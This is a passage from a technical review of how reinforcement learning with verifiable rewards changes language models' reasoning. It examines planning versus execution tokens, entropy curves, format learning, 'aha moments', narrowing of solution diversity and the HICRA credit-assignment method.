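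Much of this asymmetry comes from planning tokens being rare. If they made up 3 per cent of all tokens and every one had high entropy, they would still fill only a tenth of the high-entropy group. If only 60 per cent of them had high entropy, they would make up 6 per cent of the group, which is twice their share of the text. The comparison shows that planning phrases tend to appear where the model is uncertain, but it can't show whether the other high-entropy tokens are unimportant. Some of those may be strategic choices missing from the list, such as the substitution in the printed solution.

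### Other ways of labelling tokens

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) labels single words instead of phrases. Its planning words include "first", "therefore", "but", "wait", "if" and "how", but also "calculate" and "solve". Numbers, operators, brackets and single-letter variables count as execution. Everything else is left out, including most ordinary words, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues'. Shen, Sheng and colleagues call the method a coarse proxy and note that it misses planning without explicit markers.

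By this method, planning words made up 1.89 per cent of the labelled tokens written by Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small base model. Among the 1 per cent of tokens where the model was most uncertain, their share was about eight times as high, at 15.75 per cent. The other 84 per cent or so of the labelled tokens in this group were execution tokens, so this study also found that planning words are concentrated at uncertain points but are a minority of the tokens there.

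Shen and colleagues then tested which tokens affect the result. While the small model wrote a solution, a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, replaced single tokens where the two models' predictions differed sharply. Replacing about 4 per cent of tokens this way raised the small model's average pass@8 over six mathematics benchmarks from 36.0 to 61.4 per cent. Replacing 25 per cent at random raised it to only 55.2 per cent, so the choice of tokens mattered.

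Planning words made up 33.3 per cent of the labelled replacements, or 17.6 times their usual share. This is better evidence than a phrase count that such words matter, because the replacements changed the outcome. But the other two thirds were numbers, symbols and other execution tokens. The experiment didn't replace planning words alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from them.

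Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, used four categories instead of two. Formal reasoning covers numbers and symbols, logical structuring covers connecting words, metacognitive tokens cover checking and planning, and semantic support covers ordinary language. The categories treat some common words quite differently:

| Token | Wang and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
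|---|---|---|---|
| "wait" | planning | planning | metacognitive |
| "but" | planning | planning | logical structuring |
| "+" | execution | execution | formal reasoning |
| "the" | execution, unless inside a listed phrase | left out | semantic support |

The way tokens are grouped can affect the result. Wang and colleagues would mostly count both metacognitive tokens, such as "wait", and logical structuring tokens, such as "but", as planning, while Deng and colleagues separate them. Among the tokens whose probabilities changed most during the later, slower part of training, Deng and colleagues reported the highest proportion for formal reasoning (0.039), followed by metacognitive tokens (0.034), semantic support (0.033) and logical structuring (0.031). These differences are small, but a single planning category would not show the one between metacognitive and logical structuring tokens.

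None of these three methods measures whether a phrase helps the model solve the problem. Zhao, Dou and colleagues (2026) found in *STRIDE* that many frequent reasoning words, and many high-entropy ones, were about equally common in correct and wrong solutions. Correct solutions contained more words related to derivation and checking, while wrong ones contained more expressions of uncertainty, but the overlap was large. A model that writes "wait" more often may be catching more of its mistakes or just getting stuck more often.

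Their method, STRIDE, therefore scores phrases of two to five tokens by comparing correct and wrong solutions to the same problem:

$$S(g) = \ln\frac{P(g \mid \text{correct}) + \delta}{P(g \mid \text{wrong}) + \delta}$$

The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero, and the method also limits extreme scores. If a phrase appears in two of three correct solutions and one of three wrong ones, its score is about ln 2, or 0.69. A phrase that is equally common in correct and wrong solutions scores zero, which closely matches the result from Abdulsalam and colleagues that GRPO gives such a feature no net push. STRIDE then ignores any phrase whose average token entropy is below a threshold, so that routine text doesn't count as strategic just because it often appears in correct solutions.

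When Zhao and colleagues scored single tokens instead of phrases, the trained model's average over six mathematics benchmarks fell from 44.7 per cent to 40.4 per cent. This suggests that phrases carry useful information that single words don't, which is a further reason to doubt the single-word entries in Wang and colleagues' list.

STRIDE's scores also have weaknesses. With only six solutions per problem, a difference of two against one could easily be chance. A phrase can also be more common in correct solutions without having helped to produce them. For example, a model might write "to confirm" mainly when its answer is already right, and the phrase would still get a positive score.

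## Making routine steps reliable

A good plan still fails if the model makes a mistake while carrying it out. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps, any error ruins the answer, and each step is right 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a flawless solution is then 0.97³⁰, or about 40 per cent. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, that chance rises to about 74 per cent.

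Under the same assumptions, a model with a per-step accuracy of p can complete ln 0.5 / ln p steps without error half the time. This is about 23 steps at 97 per cent accuracy and 69 steps at 99 per cent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the general point that once step accuracy is high, small gains in it can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

A mistake in a real solution doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, because the model can recover from it. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, took correct solutions by OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, inserted an arithmetic error into an early step, and let the model write the rest. In one set of tests, about 208 of the 300 or so altered solutions still reached the right answer. If a model gets 3 per cent of its steps wrong but recovers from two thirds of those errors, only 1 per cent of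 steps contain an error that it doesn't recover from, and its chance of a right answer is again about 74 per cent. Better checking can therefore raise accuracy as much as better arithmetic, and it's impossible to tell from final answers alone which of them improved.

Individual steps are rewarded only through the final answer. In a simplified model of training, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) derives that a run reinforces an intermediate step only to the extent that the step makes a correct final answer more likely. In the 30-step example, a correct step leads to a correct answer only if the other 29 are also correct. That happens about 41 per cent of the time when each step is 97 per cent accurate, but only 0.15 per cent of the time when each is 80 per cent accurate. A model with very unreliable steps would therefore get almost no signal to improve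 them.

An experiment on probability problems fits this account. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained chat-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters to compute probabilities in networks of ten cause-and-effect variables. When the starting model was competent enough, training reduced both calculation errors and derivation errors, such as ignoring a dependency between two variables. The 3-billion-parameter models tried to work through the steps before training but rarely succeeded, and after training they gave only an answer.

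Reinforcement learning can make routine steps more reliable. But Lu and colleagues compared models only before and after training, so their results don't show when in a run the improvement happens. The main evidence on timing comes from measures of confidence.

### Confidence on execution tokens

Wang and colleagues, who devised the Strategic Grams list, followed execution tokens through training runs on eight language and vision-language models. Typically, the relative perplexity of these tokens fell sharply at first and then flattened. Their token entropy also fell and stayed well below that of planning tokens. A few of the stronger models showed little or no sign of this stage. Wang and colleagues take the fall in perplexity to mean that the model quickly becomes "confidently correct in its procedural steps".

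The curves show that the model becomes more confident in routine steps, but not that it gets more of them right. A model that gives 99 per cent probability to 7 × 8 = 54 has the same low perplexity and entropy at that point as one equally sure of 56. The reward favours right answers, so some of the new confidence is probably justified. But in one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Wang and colleagues found no fall in the number of errors unrelated to planning.

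The entropy and perplexity curves may also measure almost the same thing. When a model samples text from its own unaltered probabilities, the average negative log-probability of the tokens it writes equals its average entropy, apart from sampling noise. If execution entropy fell from 0.4 to 0.2, relative perplexity would fall to about e^(−0.2), or 0.82. So if the perplexity figures come from the model's own rollouts, their agreement with the entropy figures adds little evidence.

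Researchers can estimate the effect of confidence alone by sharpening a model's predictions without training it. One method raises the probability of each whole response to the fourth power and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This makes the model more consistent, whether the response it favours is right or wrong. If a problem has only two possible responses and the right one has a probability of 60 per cent, sharpening raises that to 84 per cent. If the right one starts at 40 per cent, sharpening lowers it to 16 per cent.

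Zhang and colleagues tried an approximate version of this on three base models. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points, compared with about 13 for reinforcement learning. Given eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems with sharpening and 408 without it. The model's gain therefore came mostly from more reliably solving problems it could already solve. On the harder AIME problems, sharpening gave no consistent gain, and the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent.

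These figures probably understate the value of confidence early in a run, because Zhang and colleagues sampled their ordinary attempts at a temperature of 0.6, while many training runs use 1.0. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 1.0 the model follows its own probabilities exactly, and lower values favour the likelier tokens, so the ordinary attempts in their comparison already came from a somewhat sharpened model.

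### The rising stage and the plateau

Other work divides a run by the shape of its entropy and accuracy curves instead of by type of token. In *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 90,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy climbed quickly while entropy fell in what they call the rising stage, and both changed slowly in the plateau stage. They drew the boundary as a line on the curves, roughly where these flatten. A later experiment meant only for the plateau began at step 200, so the boundary was presumably no later than that. Each step included 16 weight updates.

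This boundary marks only a change in speed, so the study's description of what changed before and after it is more useful.

During the rising stage, most of the entropy drop came from incorrect rollouts. Their entropy started higher than that of correct rollouts and fell faster. It fell fastest in tokens that appeared only in incorrect rollouts. Many of the tokens whose entropy fell most were unrelated to mathematics, such as "ornament", "enraged" and fragments of garbled text. Digits, operators, brackets and LaTeX commands for fractions and roots became more frequent.

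The researchers also counted three kinds of defective response, and all three became much rarer. Deng and colleagues explain the counting in their companion study:

| Defect | What counted | How they detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Format violation | No boxed answer, or more than one | Counting the box command in the text |
| Irrelevant content | Garbled or repetitive text | A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as judge |
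| Language mixing | Chinese characters in the response | An automatic character search |

Deng and colleagues suggest that penalties for incorrect rollouts drive this early learning. The entropy figures alone don't establish that, because the kinds of incorrect rollouts also change during training. Early ones include garbled text, while later ones may mostly be fluent solutions containing a mistake. Average entropy among incorrect rollouts would then fall even if the learning came entirely from rewards for correct rollouts.

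Some evidence suggests that the penalties aren't essential. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained OLMo-2-1B on grade-school problems with four versions of GRPO, one of which reinforced above-average rollouts without penalising the rest. After 80 steps, the four versions' average accuracy ranged from 49.7 to 53.7 per cent, close to the standard version's 52.6. This is only a partial test, because the model was smaller, the problems were easier, and Hou compared accuracy rather than entropy.

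Deng and colleagues found that, during the plateau, an update changed the probability of more than 99 per cent of tokens by less than 0.06. The larger changes occurred mostly on tokens where the model was uncertain.

Deng and colleagues give a proportion for each of their four types of token, and it is slightly higher for numbers and symbols than for the others. Each proportion is probably the share of that type's tokens that changed a lot. It can't be the type's share of all changed tokens, because the four add up to only 0.137. If this reading is right, the number of changes also depends on how common each type is. An average test response from the trained model had 969 tokens, of which about 501 were numbers and symbols and 26 were connecting words like "but". Checking and planning words such as "wait" averaged about one per 50 responses, so most of the late learning in this run can't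 have been on them.

This fits poorly with the idea that execution is finished before planning takes over, but it doesn't rule it out, because a new strategy also changes which numbers and symbols the model writes. For example, if a model learns to substitute a variable instead of expanding brackets, most of the change will appear in the symbols it writes.

### Separating execution from format

The rising stage overlaps with format learning. The three defects that became rarer are a format error and two failures to stay on task, not calculation errors.

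Wang and colleagues' curves have the same problem, since their execution tokens include formatting. Suppose a response has 200 execution tokens with an average entropy of 0.4, and ten of them are formatting tokens with an entropy of 2.0 each. If the model becomes certain about those ten and nothing else changes, the average falls by a quarter, to 0.3, even though the model is no better at arithmetic. Because tag rates can also rise steeply early in a run, we can't tell from the timing of the drop which kind of learning caused it.

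A better test starts with a model that already uses the format. Hou put three solved examples in the prompt, and the model then followed the required format in about 98 per cent of its responses before any training. Hou measured accuracy on held-out problems in two ways, by sampling at temperature 1.0 and by always taking the most likely token. The first of two 200-step runs went as follows:

| Measure | Start | End |
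|---|---|---|
| Responses in the required format | 98.7% | 93.1% |
| Accuracy when sampling | 21.4% | 47.0% |
| Accuracy with the most likely token | 42.3% | 52.0% |
| Token entropy | 0.72 | about 0.11 |

Accuracy on sampled responses more than doubled while use of the format fell slightly, so better formatting can't explain the gain. The second run was similar, with accuracy rising from 22.9 to 50.3 per cent.

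The two accuracy measures also help to separate confidence from correctness. Sampled accuracy rose by about 26 points, while accuracy when the model always chose its most likely token rose by only about 10. So about 10 points of the sampled gain came from the model's first choices leading to the right answer more often, and the other 16 came from the model departing from those choices less often or less harmfully.

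Small slips are enough to produce a gap as large as the one at the start, when responses averaged 107 tokens. If each sampled token had a 0.65 per cent chance of derailing a solution that would otherwise have succeeded, about half of those solutions would fail. This applies the 30-step calculation to tokens, and it suggests why falling entropy can bring large gains early in a run even if the model learns no new arithmetic.

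Hou also trained the model with a reward for format alone. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 18.3 per cent to 26.0 in one run and 22.5 in another, compared with 44.4 per cent with the ordinary correctness reward. These increases were 30 and 16 per cent of the gain from the correctness reward, far less than in the runs on Qwen mathematics models, where a format reward often produced most of that gain.

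*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports the opposite result. Accuracy on 5,000 competition problems rose from 51.0 to 85.8 per cent, but accuracy among boxed answers hardly changed. The change in how often the model boxed its answers alone reproduced 94 per cent of the gain.

Accuracy among formatted answers is a useful check, but it can stay level while a model gets better at hard problems. This can happen if the model first boxes its answers only on easy problems and later boxes them on hard ones too. Lenient accuracy avoids this because it is measured on the same problems at every checkpoint.

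### Measuring the steps themselves

Holding the format fixed does not separate execution from planning. Hou's model may have become better at choosing which numbers to multiply rather than at multiplying them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and versions of it trained with reinforcement learning, a plan outlining the main steps and left the models to work out the details. The plan made the original model less accurate on four of five benchmarks. The trained versions mostly held steady or improved slightly, although the best one fell from 50.4 to 47.9 per cent on AIME problems.

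The trained models did better with a plan they were given, but an outline can lower accuracy, so this test does not isolate execution well. The researchers also split each problem into smaller questions. The original model answered every part correctly for 3.3 per cent of AIME problems and the best trained version for 17.5 per cent. The set has only 30 problems, so 3.3 per cent is a single problem. Both figures are far below the models' accuracy on the whole problems, perhaps because a model can reach the answer without solving every part.

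These results don't show the order of events within a run, because that takes repeated measurements. Bangera and Gupta tested 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, from step 200 to step 2,600. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent over that period. At each checkpoint they trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to tell solutions with an inserted arithmetic error from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, with no clear trend. Another probe, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance during the reasoning steps.

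Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed how the model produces its answer but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. However, their first checkpoint was at step 200, so they would have missed an execution phase that ended before then. A model could also make fewer errors of its own without becoming better at representing errors that someone else inserts.

The share of correct answers that also have correct reasoning is a closer measure of what the execution phase is supposed to improve. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tracked this share while training Qwen2.5-32B, using another language model to judge the solutions. The share began to rise in the first few steps and kept rising slowly throughout the run. By about step 180, the model got nearly all the easier training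 problems right, but many of its correct answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

Those flaws probably remain because a problem stops contributing to training once every rollout is correct. Reliability could therefore improve quickly while mistakes still reduce the reward, then more slowly, without ever becoming complete. But Wen and colleagues' measure covers the logic of a solution as well as its calculations, so the slow rise could come from better planning.

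None of these studies tracks the accuracy of single steps across checkpoints. Researchers could measure it by giving every checkpoint the same partial solutions, each cut off just before a result (after "17 × 24 =", for example), and checking the next number. The plan and layout would then be identical, and the model wouldn't need to write an answer tag. If the tag rate levelled off before this accuracy began to rise, format and execution would be separate phases. If entropy at those points fell while accuracy stayed flat, the model's predictions would be growing more confident without its arithmetic improving.

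## The later shift toward planning language

Much of the interest in a planning phase goes back to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature*, describes the run, which started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and lasted 10,400 steps, with one reward for correct answers and another for format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and the responses grew steadily longer.

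Partway through the run, while solving an equation with nested square roots, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. DeepSeek presents this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink. But the new attempt in the printed excerpt opens by squaring both sides, as the first did. The model was clearly going back over its work, but it may not have found a new strategy.

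DeepSeek also counted uses of ten reflective words, including "wait", "but", "verify" and "check". Their count rose gradually, by a factor of five to seven over the run, but "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages.

The timing of those spikes is hard to interpret, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. DeepSeek attributes a jump in accuracy and response length at that point to the new limit, so some of the late rise in "wait" may have come from it too.

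The growth in response length also affects the word counts. Liu and colleagues compared the model before and after the run on 500 competition problems. Correct responses grew from an average of 621 characters to 4,965, and incorrect ones from 1,039 to 8,206, about eightfold in both cases. If DeepSeek counted words per response, a five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words means that they became no more frequent relative to length. This comparison is rough because the two measurements come from different samples.

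Accuracy by difficulty is also weak evidence of an order. On the easier levels of the MATH problem set, the model soon reached 90 to 95 per cent and stayed there, while on the hardest level it climbed from about 55 to 90 per cent. This could be because hard problems needed better strategies, which the model learned later, or because a single kind of improvement took longer to show on hard problems.

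### Reflection before the run

Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base's responses already contained self-reflection before any reinforcement learning, such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The reinforcement learning run made such passages more common.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs whose base models almost never wrote it, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but only one trained model used the word more than trivially. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B rose from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent but wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other reflective openings, such as "hmm" and "hold on", didn't take its place.

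In OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints from every stage, the word's rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during mid-training, a late part of pretraining that included worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised it from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0. But the rate fell slightly when Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no drift penalty.

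Reinforcement learning can even remove the word "wait". Kou and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write it 7.5 times per thousand tokens, then trained the model with GRPO. After 400 steps the word had disappeared, while accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent. Large gains in accuracy therefore don't require the word, and a rise in its frequency partly reflects the base model and the training recipe. A model can also reconsider a step without writing "wait", so a longer list of phrases is a better test of whether it does.

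### More varied phrases and longer responses

Wang and colleagues provide that test with their Strategic Grams list. In most of the models they trained, the semantic entropy of planning phrases rose, while the conditional entropy of the steps that followed stayed about the same. Responses grew longer and accuracy rose over the same period.

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that once a model performs routine steps reliably, it improves mainly by exploring more strategies. They see an aha moment as the visible sign of a model discovering a powerful strategy and reinforcing it. Responses grow longer because planning, case analysis and checking all add text.

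The curves fit this account, but they don't show a clear switch. In the Qwen models, semantic entropy rose steadily, so the main sign of a later phase is the flattening of the execution curves. Any quantities that rise throughout a run will also be correlated, whether or not one causes another.

Responses may also grow longer for a simpler reason. Liu and colleagues point out that standard GRPO favours longer wrong answers because it divides each response's advantage by its number of tokens. An advantage of −0.58 becomes a penalty of 0.0058 per token in a wrong response of 100 tokens, but only 0.00058 in one of 1,000.

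They tested the effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B by removing both this division and the division by the standard deviation. With standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as the reward levelled off. With the corrected version, length still rose along with the reward but didn't keep growing in the same way, and wrong answers were much shorter. Some of the growth in length therefore comes from the algorithm rather than better planning, though the bias doesn't explain all of it.

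### Which errors became rarer

Wang and colleagues also looked at failed rollouts. They read a sample by hand to identify four types of failure, then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, choose the most important one for each rollout:

- the response was unrelated to the problem or showed no basic understanding of it
- it contained an error in routine work, such as algebra or substitution
- its overall plan was flawed
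- it was actually acceptable

In every model plotted, planning errors fell by more than all other errors combined. In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the other errors didn't fall at all.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model masters execution first, since calculation mistakes should then have become rarer early on. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's routine work may have improved without producing more correct answers, because a wrong plan fails even when executed perfectly. This could explain why better execution didn't raise accuracy, but not why the number of other errors stayed level. If a model with a good plan stops making calculation mistakes, those failures should disappear from the count.

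A more complete explanation is that, as planning improves, execution errors that used to be counted as planning errors are counted separately. Suppose that half of 100 solutions have a bad plan, that 40 per cent contain a calculation error, and that the two are independent. If GPT-4o classifies every solution with a bad plan as a planning error, it will count 50 planning errors and 20 others. If bad plans later fall to 20 per cent and calculation errors to 25 per cent, it will count 20 planning errors and, among the 80 solutions with good plans, 20 others. The number of other errors is unchanged even though execution has improved a lot.

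The result is therefore compatible with better execution but is not evidence of it. The comparison also depends on how common each error was at the start. If planning errors fell from 60 to 30 and others from 20 to 10, planning errors would show the larger drop even though both had halved. Wang and colleagues base their argument on how much each type of error fell, which leaves open whether execution errors fell first.

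The classifications could also be wrong. Kou and colleagues had two language models judge whether sentences from OLMo-3 revised an earlier step, and compared the results with labels agreed by human experts. The experts' labels showed revisions rising from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent over training. One model's labels also showed a rise, but the other's showed a fall from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent. The test used only 60 sentences and a different question from the one given to GPT-4o, but it shows that a model's labelling errors can reverse the apparent trend.

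### Whether planning gets better, and whether that causes the gains

The semantic entropy curves support only the claim that planning phrases become more varied. A model could use more varied phrases without planning any better, or it could plan better while most of its later gains came from something else. Zhao and colleagues found that many reasoning words are about as common in wrong solutions as in correct ones.

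The error analysis gives some support to the claim that planning improves. Kou and colleagues provide more direct evidence for one part of planning, noticing mistakes. They gave OLMo-3 checkpoints partial solutions, some correct and some with an arithmetic error added, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Over the run, the share of solutions followed by "wait" rose from 47.1 to 73.7 per cent for flawed solutions and from 19.9 to 25.4 per cent for correct ones. The model raised more false alarms, but it became better at distinguishing flawed solutions from correct ones. The test didn't measure whether the model then fixed the error.

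Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero to each question on which it sometimes reflected. On nearly half of these questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. This comparison may understate the benefit of reflection, because the model probably reflects more often when it is already having difficulty.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of an aha moment, applied to one problem and one checkpoint at a time. All earlier checkpoints must consistently fail on the problem and rarely change strategy partway through a solution. At the checkpoint in question, solutions with such a change must also be more accurate than solutions overall:

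$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{change of strategy}) - P(\text{correct}) > \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a chosen threshold. A rise in "wait" across a whole run meets none of these conditions by itself. Even a moment that met them all would show only that changing strategy went with success at that checkpoint, since the same solutions might also have been longer or more careful.

None of this establishes that better planning causes the later gains. To test that, researchers would need to change how a run treats planning and see whether accuracy changes. Wang and colleagues try this with HICRA, a method that gives planning tokens extra credit.

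### Fewer approaches to each problem

Other studies find that a model's solutions to any one problem become more alike, which seems to contradict the idea that its range of strategies grows. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* found that diversity fell over 200 steps. It also grouped responses by the structure of their reasoning. For most training problems, the responses fell into two to four groups. About 45 per cent of training problems had no more than two groups, compared with 22 per cent of problems the model hadn't trained on.

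The same study looked for three-word fragments that appeared in at least half of the responses to a problem. Fragments of algebra and symbolic reasoning increased faster than stock phrases such as "to solve this problem". Planning phrases could become more varied even as the mathematics became more uniform, and searching only for a list of those phrases would miss most of this convergence.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models' token entropy rose during training, meaning their individual word choices became less predictable, while their final answers became less varied. Part of this narrowing occurs because the models answer correctly more often. If a model's share of correct answers to a problem rises from 40 to 90 per cent, the share of wrong answers, which can differ from one another, falls from 60 to 10 per cent.

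*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) separates the variety of strategies among correct solutions from the variety of ways to write out a single strategy. A fall in overall entropy could mean that the model makes fewer errors or that it uses fewer valid strategies. Looking only at correct responses helps distinguish the two. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) did this with a chat-tuned Qwen2.5 model. After GRPO, the model's correct responses were less diverse on all six mathematics benchmarks by all three measures, so the narrowing wasn't only a loss of wrong answers.

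In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) counted the lost solutions exactly by using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as either 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every valid solution to a puzzle. They sampled 320 responses per puzzle and measured what share of the valid solutions appeared. They studied one run with GRPO and another with PPO, an older algorithm that usually estimates advantages with a separate learned model.

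| Run | Step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO | 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO | 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO | 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO | 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

In the PPO run, the range of solutions first widened and then narrowed. The early widening is hard to separate from format learning, because fewer than 3 per cent of the base model's responses were in a valid format. The later narrowing was not only due to failures on hard puzzles, since the share of solutions found fell from 0.564 to 0.286 even on the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275.

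Zhou and Li then tested whether the model could no longer carry out the missing solutions or had merely stopped starting them. They supplied only the first number and operation, such as "4 ×", and let the model continue. At step 275, it completed a valid solution with the supplied opening 21.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent when it had to find that opening itself. The rate with a supplied opening had been 11.3 per cent at step 50, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions even though it now rarely started them.

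This pattern differs from the one Wang and colleagues describe, because execution was still improving between steps 50 and 275 and the model's choice of openings was narrowing. Pass@1 rose 5.6-fold over those steps, while success from supplied openings less than doubled. Some of the remaining gain probably came from the model settling on openings it could finish, and some from better formatting.

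Countdown solutions are very short, so Zhou and Li also used six mathematics benchmarks to compare Qwen2.5 base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. At 7 billion parameters, average pass@1 rose from 0.379 to 0.510, while pass@64 rose only from 0.754 to 0.760. The entropy of the first calculation fell by 30 per cent. On one word problem about baking cookies, 10 of the base model's 59 correct responses worked backwards from the final number, compared with none of the trained model's 64 responses. Of those 64, 53 set up the same kind of forward equation.

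But narrowing isn't inevitable. In OLMo-3, which had already gone through supervised and preference training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 0.508 to 0.613. The entropy of the first calculation fell only from 1.269 to 1.137, close to the 1.189 measured after supervised training.

### How overall variety can grow while each problem's shrinks

Both kinds of finding can be true of the same run because they measure variety over different sets of responses. Wang and colleagues' semantic entropy pools phrases across problems, while the studies of narrowing mostly compare responses to the same problem. If $G$ is the strategy a model uses and $X$ is the problem, the two are related by

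$$H(G) = H(G \mid X) + I(G;X)$$

The left side is the overall variety of strategies. The first term on the right is the average variety within a problem, and the second, called mutual information, measures how much the choice of strategy depends on the problem. Overall variety grows if mutual information rises by more than the average variety within a problem falls.

Suppose a model can use algebra, case analysis or working backwards. Early in training, it uses them 80, 10 and 10 per cent of the time on every problem. The entropy of its strategy choice is 0.64 nats, both within each problem and overall. Later, it always uses algebra on half of the problems, case analysis on a quarter and working backwards on the other quarter. The entropy within each problem has fallen to zero, but the overall entropy has risen to 1.04 nats. The model has learned to match its strategy to the problem, which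 improves its planning even though it now uses only one approach on each problem.

Variety can also grow inside each response. If every solution to a problem starts to include a plan, a change of approach and a final check, the model uses more kinds of planning phrase, but the solutions may still be nearly identical. The stable conditional entropy doesn't rule this out, because it also pools steps from different problems. Those steps can stay varied overall while becoming uniform within each problem.

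The structural convergence study complicates this reconciliation, because the variety of wording also fell across pooled responses to 300 problems. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B, which Wang and colleagues also trained. But the measure of variety covers all the text, most of which is execution, so planning phrases could still have become more varied.

Researchers could settle this by calculating semantic entropy from the same set of rollouts, both pooled across problems and separately for each problem. If only the pooled entropy rose, the model would be matching its planning phrases more closely to the problem. If both rose, it would also be using a wider range of planning phrases on each problem. Comparing whole solutions would then show whether it was also trying more approaches.

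## Giving planning tokens extra credit

If weak planning limits a model late in a run, training harder on planning tokens should raise its accuracy. Wang and colleagues built HICRA (Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment) on this idea. It is a version of GRPO that changes the advantage only for planning tokens.

### How HICRA changes the advantage

For a token with the ordinary advantage $A$, HICRA uses

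$$A^{\text{HICRA}} = \begin{cases} A + \alpha\,|A| & \text{for planning tokens} \\ A & \text{for execution tokens} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. The added term is never negative, so it raises the advantage of planning tokens in failed rollouts as well as in successful ones. Take a group in which 25 per cent of rollouts are correct, and define the advantage as reward minus group mean, as Wang and colleagues do. Planning tokens in a correct rollout go from 0.75 to 0.90, and those in a wrong one go from −0.25 to −0.20. Planning tokens therefore get 20 per cent more credit for a success and 20 per cent less blame for a failure. Wang and colleagues expect this to make the model explore more strategies and reinforce the good ones faster.

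### A bonus that doesn't depend on success

The reduced blame has a side effect. With a success rate of $p$, the ordinary advantage is $1-p$ for a correct rollout and $-p$ for a wrong one, which averages to zero:

$$p(1-p) - (1-p)p = 0$$

The added term doesn't average to zero, because both parts are now positive:

$$\alpha\,[\,p(1-p) + (1-p)p\,] = 2\alpha p(1-p)$$

This is 0.075 at a success rate of 25 per cent and peaks at 0.1 when half the rollouts succeed. HICRA therefore makes a phrase on the Strategic Grams list more common even if it appears equally often in correct and wrong rollouts, whereas GRPO would have no net effect on how common it is.

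The bonus can reinforce a phrase that appears more often in wrong rollouts than in correct ones. Suppose "hold on", which is on the list, appears in 4 per cent of correct rollouts and 5 per cent of wrong ones. GRPO would make it rarer. HICRA multiplies the first figure by 1.2 and the second by 0.8, giving 4.8 against 4.0, so the phrase becomes more common. HICRA reinforces a rare phrase unless it is at least 1.5 times as common in wrong rollouts as in correct ones. This threshold is lower for phrases the model already uses often.

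HICRA also weakens the contrast between good and bad plans on problems that the model usually solves. The gap between the advantages of planning tokens in correct and wrong rollouts is 1 under GRPO and $1 + \alpha(1-2p)$ under HICRA, where $p$ is the success rate. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the gap under HICRA is 1.1 at a success rate of 25 per cent but only 0.9 at 75 per cent. At the higher success rate, the model learns less about which plans work, but HICRA still encourages it to use planning phrases.

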